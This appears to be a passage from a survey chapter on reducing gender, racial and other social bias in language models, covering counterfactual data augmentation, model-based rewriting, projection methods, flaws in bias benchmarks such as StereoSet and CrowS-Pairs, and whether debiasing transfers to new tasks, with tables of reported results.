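In Spanish, changing one word can make a sentence ungrammatical. "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" means "the German engineer is very skilled". If the engineer is a woman, four words change to give "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta".

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, make these changes in four steps. A program analyses the sentence's grammar, changes the gender of one noun that refers to a person, works out which other words have to agree with it, and writes those words in their new forms. For the third step, the program chooses the combination of grammatical tags with the highest probability under

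P(m) ∝ Π φ(mᵢ) ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

Here mᵢ is the tag of word i, such as "masculine singular", and the product runs over each word i and the word j that it depends on grammatically. ψ is high when the two tags fit together, and φ is higher when a word keeps its original tag, so the program doesn't change more than it needs to.

The program gave the correct form for 90% of the words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, not counting the noun the researchers had already changed. It made errors in phrases such as "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer), because it could not detect that both nouns described the same man.

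The researchers then trained small language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages, plus the rewritten copies. The table gives the Spanish model's log-probabilities for three ways to begin a sentence about a good engineer. A value closer to zero means the opening is more likely.

| | Original text | Plain word swapping | Full rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "El ingeniero bueno" (a man) | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
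| "La ingeniera buena" (a woman) | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| "El ingeniera bueno" (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |

Plain swapping left the gap between the two correct phrases about the same (3.8 instead of 3.7) and made the ungrammatical phrase the most likely of the three. Full rewriting reduced the gap to 2.0. Across all the test phrases, full rewriting cut the measured stereotyping by a factor of 5.0 in Spanish but only 1.2 in Italian, and the average across the four languages was 2.5.

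### Swapping during pretraining

Augmentation can work at different stages of training. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) applied it during pretraining and compared it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the model can't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout needs no word list and doesn't target any particular group.

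The researchers pretrained two masked-word models from scratch on Wikipedia text with swapped copies. These were BERT Large, with 334 million parameters, and ALBERT Large, with 18 million. For comparison, they continued training the public versions of both models with more dropout. They then measured four kinds of gender association:

- **Pronouns:** the correlation between how readily a model links "she" to an occupation and the share of women in that occupation.
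- **Similarity:** the same kind of correlation, based on whether the model considers "A nurse is walking" closer in meaning to "A woman is walking" or "A man is walking".
- **Biographies:** how steeply women's advantage in TPR rises with their share of an occupation in Bias in Bios.
- **Names:** how many words, on average, the model suggests significantly more often for one gender when it completes a sentence about a named person.

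Zero is the ideal score for the first two measures, and lower is better for the other two.

| | BERT: original | Dropout | CDA | ALBERT: original | Dropout | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

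Neither method was better overall. In BERT, dropout reduced the associations with pronouns and names more than augmentation did. But it lowered the score for resolving pronouns from 0.93 to 0.88, while augmentation lowered it only to 0.92. Augmentation was much better on similarity. It hardly changed the results for names in BERT, probably because its word list didn't include names.

The biography measure didn't improve with either method. Webster and colleagues suspect that errors in the dataset's labels played a part, but swapping also doesn't guarantee equal error rates, because it only teaches a model to treat counterfactual pairs alike. A classifier that relies on the word "operated", as in the earlier example, would still miss more female surgeons, because fewer of their biographies contain it.

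In another experiment, the researchers replaced only names beginning with A to M. When they chose the gender of each new name at random, the score for those names fell from 3.9 to 1.2. The score for names from N to Z also fell, from 2.5 to 2.0, even though none were replaced, so some of the benefit may spread beyond the word list. However, replacing names with others of the same gender lowered the A to M score to 2.5, about the same as always using the opposite gender (2.6), so some of the reduction must come from mixing up the names rather than from changing their gender.

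The improvements partly remained after fine-tuning. When Webster and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge sentence similarity, gender associations grew in the original model. In the treated versions, these associations either stayed near zero or grew but remained weaker than in the original. The researchers also trained on the swapped copies alone, which changed the scores more but sometimes reversed the association between gender and occupation, as we might expect from the arithmetic above.

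### Changing pronouns partway through

Pretraining a large model again is expensive, so researchers have also tested changing the text for only part of pretraining. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the last 7% of pretraining from saved checkpoints of four next-word prediction models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models saw the same text in the same order, except that feminine pronouns replaced the masculine ones. Unlike a swap, this change goes only one way, so it makes the text more female instead of balancing it.

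The models then chose the stereotyped pronoun less often in a version of WinoBias, and the largest went from choosing mostly stereotyped answers to choosing mostly the opposite ones. CrowS-Pairs scores also improved, most clearly in the larger models, and general language ability hardly changed. But a lower WinoBias score may not mean that the link between gender and occupation has weakened. Women dominate half of the occupations in the test, so a model that always answered "she" would get a neutral score of 50%, although this can't fully explain the result for the largest model, which went past neutral.

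Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a more selective change near the start of pretraining in OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion parameters. They first found occupations for which a model resolved pronouns correctly when the answer fitted the stereotype and incorrectly when it didn't. In documents that mentioned these occupations, they changed the stereotyped pronouns to the other gender. They did this separately for stereotypically male and stereotypically female occupations, then retrained the model on that stretch of pretraining text.

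Bias fell in both models and for both sets of occupations, though some remained. This is stronger evidence about cause than the correlation Yahia and colleagues found, because Nadkarni and colleagues changed only the pronouns. It also suggests that the occupation and the pronoun don't have to refer to the same person for the change to reduce bias, since the method only required them to be in the same document. The researchers tested each model immediately after training it on the altered text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through the rest of pretraining.

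### Having a model rewrite the text

Word lists can't account for context. Tokpo and Calders (2024) found in *FairFlow* that the swapping program by Hall Maudslay and colleagues changed a woman's "Bachelor and Masters" degrees into "Spinster and Mistresses". The program also left "herself" unchanged in a sentence about a man because the word wasn't on its list. Several projects have therefore trained language models to do the rewriting.

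In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 98,583 pieces of text so that a person's gender, race or age changed. They used these examples to train a 406-million-parameter model, the perturber. Given a text, a word in it that indicates a group, and a new group, the perturber rewrites everything that refers to the same person. In one test, it correctly changed "her friends cheek" to "his friends cheek", while a rule-based program wrote "him friends cheek". It scored 86.7 out of 100 for overlap with human rewrites, compared with 80.6 and 72.3 for two rule-based programs.

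The researchers ran the perturber over the training data for RoBERTa and pretrained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. They replaced the original passages instead of adding copies, so the amount of text stayed the same. HolisticBias compares the model's probabilities for sentences that are identical except for how they describe people, such as by naming different ethnic groups. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the probabilities differ significantly, so a lower score is better. For CrowS-Pairs, a score of 50 is neutral.

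| | RoBERTa, 16 GB of text | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias: gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| HolisticBias: race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| HolisticBias: age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs: gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs: race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs: age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |

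Gender bias fell on both tests and with both amounts of text. The results for race and age were mixed, perhaps because 70% of the rewriting examples were about gender. FairBERTa was as accurate as RoBERTa on six standard language tasks, with averages of 84.7 and 84.3 for the larger versions.

Qian and colleagues also used the perturber on the fine-tuning data. They measured how often a classifier changed its answer when the perturber altered the group in a text. For the larger RoBERTa, the rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2% on average, but on one of the five tasks it rose from 4.0% to 6.5%. Since the perturber produced both the training examples and the test, the drop in the average may partly reflect the classifier adapting to the perturber's style.

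FairFlow avoids the need for human rewrites. A user supplies one pair of words, such as "she" and "he", and the system builds its own rewriting model in four stages:

1. A classifier learns to tell the two words apart from their BERT vectors, then finds other words in the text that indicate gender.
2. A second network separates the part of each word's vector that represents gender, exchanges it for the other gender's average, and finds the word closest to the result. This produces pairs such as "countess" and "count".
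3. The system swaps the paired words in a body of text. One model then looks for words that don't fit their context, and another fills in something more natural.
4. A BART model, the same type as the perturber, learns to rewrite whole texts from these corrected examples.

Tokpo and Calders tested the rewritten text by using it to fine-tune BERT to sort biographies into male-dominated and female-dominated occupations, and to recognise toxic comments. They deliberately made the training data unbalanced. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts a text, so lower values suggest more natural writing.

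| | Biographies: perplexity | Biographies: TPR gap | Comments: perplexity | Comments: TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 41.0 | 13.3 points | 69.7 | 12.0 points |
| Word and name swapping | 43.5 | 5.5 | 76.4 | 1.0 |
| FairFlow with a hand-made word list | 42.8 | 4.4 | 65.8 | 0.5 |
| FairFlow, fully automatic | 39.9 | 5.7 | 64.0 | 4.0 |

The fully automatic version produced the most natural text but was no fairer than ordinary swapping. It also successfully changed the gender in the comments less often, about 71% of the time compared with 79% for ordinary swapping. The test set had only about 1,000 comments, so gaps of 0.5 and 1.0 points differ by roughly one comment.

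All three methods narrowed the gap for biographies, whereas Webster and colleagues saw no improvement. One likely reason is that Tokpo and Calders changed the task data, while Webster and colleagues changed only the pretraining text and then fine-tuned on ordinary biographies. This fits Steed and colleagues' evidence that the task data can produce TPR gaps on its own. Swapping also had more to correct because the training data was artificially imbalanced. Women made up only 12% of one class, which encouraged the classifier to rely on pronouns and names, the words that the method swaps.

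### Adding context and removing unclear text

Fine-tuning on swapped text can make a model worse at language. Parihar, Parde and colleagues attribute this to swapped sentences that are too simple and too unlike the model's original training text (*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, 2026). Their method, Context-CDA, swaps the gendered words in news commentary, then uses the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 to rephrase each sentence with more context.

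The larger model's writing may be too complex for the small model that will learn from it, so the method removes the 30% of sentences with the highest semantic entropy. To calculate this, the researchers generate several rephrasings of a sentence and group those that have the same meaning, which they define as each implying the other. The entropy is approximately

SE ≈ −(1/N) Σ log p(Cⱼ)

where N is the number of rephrasings and p(Cⱼ) is the total probability of the group that contains rephrasing j. If all the rephrasings mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If they divide equally between two meanings, it is 0.69. A high value suggests that the small model finds the sentence ambiguous.

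The table shows the StereoSet results for gender in two of the five models tested. The ideal stereotype score is 50, and a higher language score is better.

| | BERT: stereotype score | BERT: language score | GPT-2: stereotype score | GPT-2: language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0 | 79.9 | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| Plain CDA | 58.6 | 68.4 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Context-CDA | 57.8 | 78.7 | 56.1 | 75.3 |

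Context-CDA preserved language ability much better than plain swapping but reduced stereotyping only slightly more. On CrowS-Pairs, plain swapping left GPT-2 a little closer to neutral (50.0 against 50.8). After fine-tuning for three tasks, the two methods left about the same amount of bias, except that Context-CDA did better on sentence similarity in BERT. Parihar and colleagues chose the 30% cutoff by comparing results on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the same tests they used to judge the method, so the results may make Context-CDA look slightly better than it is. The largest model they debiased was Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters.

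Another way to protect language ability, which takless computation, is to train only a small number of parameters and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Parihar and colleagues include a GPT-2 model that Xie and colleagues debiased this way in 2023, using Wikipedia text. It had a stereotype score of 60.4 and a language score of 91.0. Comparing these scores directly with Context-CDA's would be misleading, because the two sets of figures probably come from different testing procedures. The original GPT-2 has a language score of only 77.5 in the table above but scored 93.3 in the experiments by Liang and colleagues.

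### Counterfactuals that teach the wrong thing

Swapping can produce text that is grammatical but useless or harmful. For example, "She gave birth to her son" can become "He gave birth to his daughter". Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that words such as "breastfeed" and "uterus" have no male partner, so they stay in the text when the pronouns around them change. *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (2023) gives the example "She needs a gynecologist", where the person's gender matters. That paper replaces gendered words with neutral words or with phrases that mention both genders. According to the paper, this should work best on text without such meaningful references to gender.

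A developer could exclude sentences about pregnancy and anatomy from swapping. Qian and colleagues kept examples that mention body parts, which they found to be rare, because they wanted to include transgender people. Either choice can be reasonable, but a medical system trained on text with equal numbers of pregnant men and women would be poor at predicting which patients are likely to be pregnant.

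Swapping can also introduce false statements about history. The perturber changed Queen Victoria to "King Victor", who complained that living with his mother would mean "torment for many years". Such errors may do little harm when the goal is to weaken stereotypes, but Qian and colleagues advise against using the method to train a system that detects misinformation. Tokpo and Calders found that ChatGPT often left the names of public figures unchanged when they asked it to swap genders. This preserved the facts but sometimes made the sentences inconsistent.

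Some word pairs reinforce the association that swapping is supposed to remove. Lu and colleagues paired "manager" with "manageress", although people now use "manager" for both men and women. The swapped text therefore calls many women "manageresses", which teaches the model to associate "manager" with men.

In hate-speech detection, changing the group can change the correct label. Some definitions cover only attacks on marginalised groups, so a hateful comment about women might no longer count if the target becomes men. If the swapped copy keeps its original label, the classifier trains on a wrong label. Qian and colleagues also cite 2022 research by Sen and colleagues in which BERT classifiers trained on counterfactual text more often flagged harmless uses of identity words. Those experiments used a somewhat different method, but they show that augmentation can increase the false positives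 that developers often want it to prevent.

### Groups with no single opposite

Most of these methods treat gender as binary, which leaves out non-binary people. Qian and colleagues include a third category, but it combines non-binary people with people whose gender the text doesn't specify. For example, "their" in "every teacher loves their students" could refer to either group.

With more than two groups, developers also have to decide which group to change a reference to. The perturber uses six racial and ethnic categories from the US census. Making a copy for every category would produce six versions of a text about one person and 36 versions of a text about two. Qian and colleagues instead choose one different group at random and discard the original. This doesn't balance the groups exactly. If a group's original share is s and there are k groups, its new share is

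(1 − s) / (k − 1)

assuming that each text mentions one person and the program always changes that person's group. If 80% of the texts are about White people and 4% are about each of the other five groups, White people end up in 4% of the new texts and each other group in 19.2%. Choosing from all six groups, including the original one, would give each group an equal share.

Race is also harder to identify from single words. "Black" and "white" usually describe colours, so some swapping programs leave them out. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest extending their name swapping to race, but expect suitable pairs to be hard to find.

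Swapping religions in a text can require changing more than the label, because religions also differ in their practices, places and history. Replacing "Catholic" with "Muslim" in a text about a priest celebrating Mass would make little sense unless the rest changed too. Tokpo and Calders asked several models to change Catholic references to Muslim ones in a sentence about a man who converted from Orthodoxy to Roman Catholicism in 1579. In FairFlow's output, he converted to Sunni Islam, but in Llama 3's, he converted from Islam to Islam.

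Age has no natural opposite, and changing it affects other facts in the text. In one text, an eleven-year-old narrator claims to rival "most boys my age". A human annotator made the narrator eighteen and kept "boys", while the perturber made the narrator twenty and changed "boys" to "men". Changing the age on a CV may mean changing the work experience too, a problem that also complicates hiring audits.

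People often don't mention that someone has no disability. A writer may note that a colleague is deaf but would rarely describe another as "hearing", so swapping the two words produces unnatural text. Deleting the reference avoids this, but it gives the model no additional examples of deaf people in ordinary jobs. Adding "deaf" to some texts that mention no disability would help more, although the rest of the text has to remain plausible. A text about an accountant preparing a tax return could otherwise stay the same, but a story in which she overhears a conversation in the next room would need a different plot.

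## What it means to call a model debiased

Researchers often call a model "debiased" after swapping group terms in its training text, projecting a gender direction out of its vectors, or correcting its word probabilities. They may mean that it scores closer to neutral on a bias test, that a person's group can no longer be predicted from its vectors, or that it treats groups equally in a task. They usually imply that it has kept its abilities. Each of these claims can be true when the others are false.

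A model trained on StereoSet's own sentences until it preferred the stereotype in exactly half of them would get a perfect score, but it might still favour men when screening CVs. Removing group information doesn't guarantee equal error rates either. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are surgeons, and the vectors reveal nothing about gender. A classifier that uses them will label about the same share of men and women as surgeons. If it correctly labels 40 of each as surgeons, it finds half the male surgeons and all the female surgeons, so its true positive rate is 50% for men and 100% for women.

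A program that rejects every applicant treats men and women equally, but it is useless, and the model behind it keeps all its stereotypes. Training can also preserve a model's abilities without reducing its bias. After extra training on gender-swapped text, GPT-2 did slightly better on a set of language tasks but slightly worse on StereoSet's gender items.

### Five methods on the same tests

The GPT-2 result comes from *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021), an early comparison of five methods on small models. Two of the methods give a model extra training, either on swapped text (CDA) or with more dropout. Another two, INLP and SentenceDebias, use projection. The fifth, Self-Debias, prompts a model to write discriminatory text, identifies which words become more likely, and makes those words less likely in the model's normal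 output.

The table shows how often BERT and GPT-2 preferred the stereotype, in percent. The neutral score is 50.

| | StereoSet: gender | Race | Religion | CrowS-Pairs: gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: original | 60.3 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 57.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 |
| CDA | 59.6 | 56.7 | 58.4 | 56.1 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| Dropout | 60.7 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 55.3 | 59.0 | 55.2 |
| INLP | 57.3 | 57.3 | 60.3 | 51.2 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
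| Self-Debias | 59.3 | 54.3 | 57.3 | 52.3 | 56.7 | 56.2 |
| SentenceDebias | 59.4 | 57.8 | 58.7 | 52.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 |
| GPT-2: original | 62.7 | 58.9 | 63.3 | 56.9 | 59.7 | 62.9 |
| CDA | 64.0 | 57.3 | 63.6 | 56.9 | 60.7 | 51.4 |
| Dropout | 63.4 | 57.5 | 64.2 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 52.4 |
| INLP | 60.2 | 59.0 | 64.0 | 53.4 | 59.7 | 61.9 |
| Self-Debias | 60.8 | 57.3 | 60.5 | 56.1 | 53.3 | 58.1 |
| SentenceDebias | 56.1 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 56.1 | 55.4 | 35.2 |

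Only Self-Debias improved all 12 scores. INLP improved every gender score but none of the race scores, and it made BERT's race score on CrowS-Pairs much worse. For religion, CDA brought GPT-2's score almost to neutral on CrowS-Pairs but did not help on StereoSet. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 items on religion, so the 11-point improvement amounts to 12 items.

Results differed again on SEAT, a test that compares sentence vectors. It showed no significant gender bias in the original GPT-2, although the same model gave the stereotype a higher probability in 62.7% of StereoSet's gender items. Self-Debias leaves the vectors unchanged, so SEAT can't assess it, and the method can't help a classifier that uses those vectors.

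### Scoring better by getting worse

Meade and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues, warn that a model answering at random looks unbiased because its stereotype score is 50%. Partly damaging a model has a similar effect. Suppose a model prefers the stereotype in 64% of items and a meaningful option over a meaningless one in 92%. If damage makes it answer half the items at random, its stereotype score falls to 57% and its language score to 71%. The model looks less biased if only the stereotype score is reported, so researchers need to report both.

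The next table shows how the models' abilities changed after treatment for gender bias. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks.

| | BERT: perplexity | Language score | GLUE | GPT-2: perplexity | Language score | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.5 | 84.2 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 91.0 | 73.0 |
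| CDA | 4.1 | 83.1 | 77.5 | 35.3 | 90.4 | 74.2 |
| Dropout | 4.2 | 83.0 | 76.3 | 37.4 | 90.4 | 73.2 |
| INLP | 6.2 | 80.6 | 76.8 | 42.5 | 91.6 | 73.1 |
| Self-Debias | 5.5 | 84.1 | – | 31.9 | 89.1 | – |
| SentenceDebias | 4.5 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 65.5 | 87.4 | 72.6 |

SentenceDebias gave GPT-2 its best gender score on StereoSet but more than doubled the model's perplexity. Random answers can't explain the whole drop in stereotype score from 62.7 to 56.1. GPT-2 would have had to answer about half the items at random, which would have lowered its language score to about 70, but the actual score was 87.4. A damaged model could, however, lose the finer distinction between the two meaningful options before it lost the ability to reject a meaningless one such as "our housekeeper is computer".

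GLUE scores changed by less than 1.5 points. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn whatever a task needs.

### Costs that standard tasks miss

GLUE may also be a poor test of whether debiasing has damaged a model. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, counted how many GLUE examples contain the words that debiasing affects. In the largest set of test questions, 18% of the 40,430 examples contained a female word and 8% an occupation. A model could get much worse at understanding sentences about women without much change in its average score.

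In one study, BERT was fine-tuned on each GLUE task with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), dropout or Kaneko and Bollegala's method, which separates occupation words from gender words. In all 27 combinations of task and method, the change in score was worse for examples with female words than for the whole task. On CoLA, which tests judgements of grammar, CDA lowered the score by 1.4 points overall and by 3.4 points on sentences with female words. In some combinations, the overall score rose while the score on examples with female words fell.

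The consistency of the pattern is better evidence than any single difference. On WNLI, the smallest task, CDA's drop of 3.1 points amounts to less than one of the 27 examples with female words. The word matching also looks too loose. It found a male word in all 71 WNLI examples and in 90% of the examples in another task, MNLI, perhaps because "the" contains "he".

Newer methods try to reduce bias without making the model worse at language modelling. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model to forget stereotypes while retaining anti-stereotypes, with safeguards against simply reversing the bias. They report that their method leaves less bias than earlier methods, with no loss of language modelling ability.

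### Removing a bias or hiding it

A method can also improve a score by hiding an association from the test. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued this in *Lipstick on a Pig* about older models that give each word a single vector. They examined two methods that had greatly reduced bias along the direction from "she" to "he". One was the original projection method, and the other trained new vectors that concentrated gender in their last number so that users could drop that number.

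Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original vectors, leaving out words such as "mother" that are female by definition. A program sorted the debiased vectors of these words into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original gender in 92.5% of cases after projection and 85.6% after the other method. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original gender of 88.9% of them after projection and 96.5% after the other method.

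The clusters remain because projection changes only one component of each vector. If the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" is 0.66, and 0.06 of that comes from the gender direction, projection lowers it to 0.60 and the words remain close neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but doesn't determine it. A CV classifier using these vectors could still learn to score typically male words higher than typically female ones.

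Some of the recovered information was probably about subject matter. The words most associated with men included "rookie" and "training camp", and those most associated with women included "bra" and "breastfeeding", so a program that separated sport from clothing and motherhood would also separate these male and female words. A classifier can still use subject matter as a proxy for gender, but a method that erased every difference in subject matter would also erase much of what the words mean.

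Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, looked for the same problem in BERT and ALBERT. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the vectors of female words from those of male words, then applied it to stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "engineer", in sentences without gender words. If these words' vectors contained no gender information, the probe would be right about half the time.

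They also fine-tuned the models on biographies from 14 occupations in Bias in Bios. The table gives the results for BERT. "Pronoun association" is a score like the one Steed and colleagues used. It is based on the probability of "she" or "he" in a sentence about an occupation. The counterfactual gap is the average change in the classifier's probability when a program swaps the gender in a biography.

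| | SEAT | Pronoun association | Probe accuracy | TPR gap | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.68 | 1.30 | 78% | 13.5 points | 5.1 points |
| Kaneko and Bollegala's method | 0.26 | 1.65 | 62% | 14.0 | 5.1 |
| SentenceDebias | 1.68 | 0.51 | 76% | 13.2 | 0.7 |
| CDA in pretraining | 1.15 | 0.41 | 75% | 13.2 | 4.7 |

Kaneko and Bollegala's method removed most of the bias measured by SEAT, and SentenceDebias removed none of it. The results appear to be the opposite when bias is measured by the pronoun scores. None of the methods changed the TPR gap by more than its uncertainty of two to three points.

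After SentenceDebias, the probe's answers were on average only about 2 points away from 50%, compared with 20 points in the original model, but they were right almost as often as before. The gender signal was weaker but still present, and fine-tuning can amplify a weak signal. The 62% for Kaneko and Bollegala's method is harder to interpret because the published lists have 30 different male words and 21 female ones. If every word counts equally, a probe that always answered "male" would be right 59% of the time.

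Tokpo and colleagues also criticise Steed's use of the pronoun score with projection. This kind of projection changes the model's final output but not its inner layers, so they think it mainly debiases the pronouns, not the occupations. But when they reversed the test by having the model predict the stereotyped word from the gender, SentenceDebias still had the lowest score.

### When hiding is enough

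An employer could reply that only the decisions matter, whatever a probe can find in the vectors. The SentenceDebias results partly support this. The probe could still detect gender, but swapping the gender in a biography changed the classifier's probability by only 0.7 points, down from 5.1. Hiding the association nearly met the standard of making the same decision for both texts in a counterfactual pair.

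SentenceDebias was not enough to equalize error rates, and it worked less well on another task, classifying toxic comments, where it lowered BERT's counterfactual gap only from 11.6 to 6.9 points. Adding gender-swapped copies of the examples to the fine-tuning data brought the gap down to 1.0 point on the comments and 0.8 on the biographies, even when the pretrained model had not been debiased. Tokpo and colleagues therefore recommend combining changes to the pretrained model with changes to the task data.

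The employer's argument also applies only to a finished system whose decisions someone has tested. A company that supplies a pretrained model to other developers can't know which faint signals those developers' classifiers will learn to use.

### What the stereotype tests measure

Much of the evidence for debiasing comes from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and many of their items are faulty. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a StereoSet item about race. The item begins with a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon, followed by a question about whether an exchange student is more likely to be a star of the art shows or of the football team.

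The researchers drew up a list of possible faults and checked 100 randomly chosen items from each set.

| | No faults | No faults beyond basic errors, such as spelling |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentences | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, pairs of consecutive sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar gives the answer | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, answer requires general knowledge | 22% | 28% |

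Correcting the spelling would make few CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet items valid, because the items have other flaws. One CrowS-Pairs item compares a Scottish horse with an American one, which involves no stereotype about people. Another compares a construction worker's wheelbarrow with a wheelchair, so a model may prefer "wheelbarrow" only because wheelbarrows are common on building sites. StereoSet often treats nationality as race. It also compares "caring" with "mean" for a mother, when the harmful stereotype is that mothers are more caring than fathers.

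These faults undermine the idea that a score of 50% is neutral. One item compares "Vince was poor so he had very little money" with the same sentence using "rich" instead of "poor". A competent model should prefer the first sentence, which CrowS-Pairs counts as stereotyped. If a fifth of the items were like this and a model had no preference on the rest, it would score 60%. A method that lowered its score to 50% would be introducing errors or an opposite bias.

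This was a strict check, and four of the paper's own authors did the labelling. The annotators Nangia and colleagues hired for CrowS-Pairs were much more lenient, accepting 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples and 62% of StereoSet's. A flawed test can still detect a large change in bias, but a difference of one or two points is weak evidence of any change.

### Newer tests

Researchers have more often repaired these tests than abandoned them. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) cleans up both datasets following advice from Blodgett and colleagues. Yahia and colleagues use a revised CrowS-Pairs together with StereoSet and BBQ. Chand and colleagues chose StereoSet because its meaningless options let them measure language ability separately from bias.

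*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) replaces those options with "Unknown", so that a model does not have to guess, and adds a test of free writing. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) finds that scores change when the same stereotype appears in different contexts.

As in the hiring audits, the form of the question can matter as much as its content. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) rewrote several tests in two formats and used them on 19 open models. In one format, the model answers yes or no about a single person, such as whether a school should hire Mary to teach maths. In the other, it has to choose between Mary and James. The score is the difference between how often the model favours each side, so 0 means no preference and 1 means it always favours the same side.

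On BBQ questions without enough information, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.02 in the first format and 0.26 in the second. An audit using only the first format, which covers one person at a time, would have missed almost all of the preference. The difference between the formats disappeared when the text contained the answer.

Letting a model decline to answer doesn't always remove the preference. When GPT-OSS-120B had to choose whether a man or a woman was more likely to have written a toxic sentence, it declined 48% of the time but almost always chose the man when it answered. On BBQ it declined 98% of the time, and the few answers it gave were still skewed. Models whose output described their choice as random also tended to pick the same group again when the options appeared in reverse order.

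Low scores need checking in these tests too. The comparative score averages both orders of the options, so a model that always answers "A" gets zero. This may be why some preferences nearly vanished when Marcuzzi and colleagues made models answer without reasoning first.

*Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* argues against ranking models by a single score, because different applications raise different concerns.

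### When the target and the evaluators disagree

A score is weaker evidence once developers have optimised for it. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, tested this on climate messages that three language models had written for men, women and four age groups. The aim was to make the messages for different groups equally forceful, as measured by

P = A + C + 0.1 × I

where A measures words that suggest agency, C measures certainty and I measures commands. The gap between two messages is the absolute difference in P.

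Simple rules for replacing words cut the average gap between messages for men and women from 0.73 to 0.31. Islam then had Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1, two models not used in the editing, rate how much the messages in each pair differed in assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth. Both rated the edited pairs as differing more than the original pairs, by 0.05 and 0.06 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Two methods that used a language model to rewrite the messages had the same problem, as did all three methods when applied to age.

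One possible reason is that P leaves out warmth, and the messages for women used warmer words. But the ratings changed very little, and the evaluators often disagreed about individual pairs. A human annotator's ratings of 160 pairs correlated only weakly with the models' ratings (0.21 to 0.35). The experiment shows that a target can improve while another reasonable measure gets worse, but it doesn't show which of the two a reader would agree with.

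Another method accepted an edit only if a separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, rated the messages as more similar afterwards, so that judge's scores can't be used as evidence that the method worked. In Gemma's ratings, the best version that edited one message per pair reduced the difference by only 0.02 points for gender and 0.03 for age. Some accepted edits also changed the content. One passed the automatic checks on wording but changed the age group the message addressed and one of its main recommendations.

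## Whether debiasing carries over to new tasks, domains and groups

Developers rarely use a model only in the setting where they reduced its bias. Suppose a company has reduced gender bias in a model that scores CVs for engineering jobs. It might next use the model on CVs for nursing jobs (a new domain), to write performance reviews (a new task), or with a reworded instruction (a new prompt). It might also hope that the same debiasing reduces bias against disabled applicants (a new group). An improvement can last through one of these changes but not another.

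### The same task with different text

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether debiasing RoBERTa carries over to new domains and tasks, so that one developer could debias a model and others could then fine-tune it without further precautions. They fine-tuned the model on one dataset with a debiasing method, discarded its final classification layer, and fine-tuned the rest on a second dataset without debiasing.

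For hate speech, they used the penalty on identity words that Kennedy and colleagues had developed. One dataset came from Gab and the other from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Their measure of bias is

FPR gap = Σ |FPR(z) − FPR(overall)|

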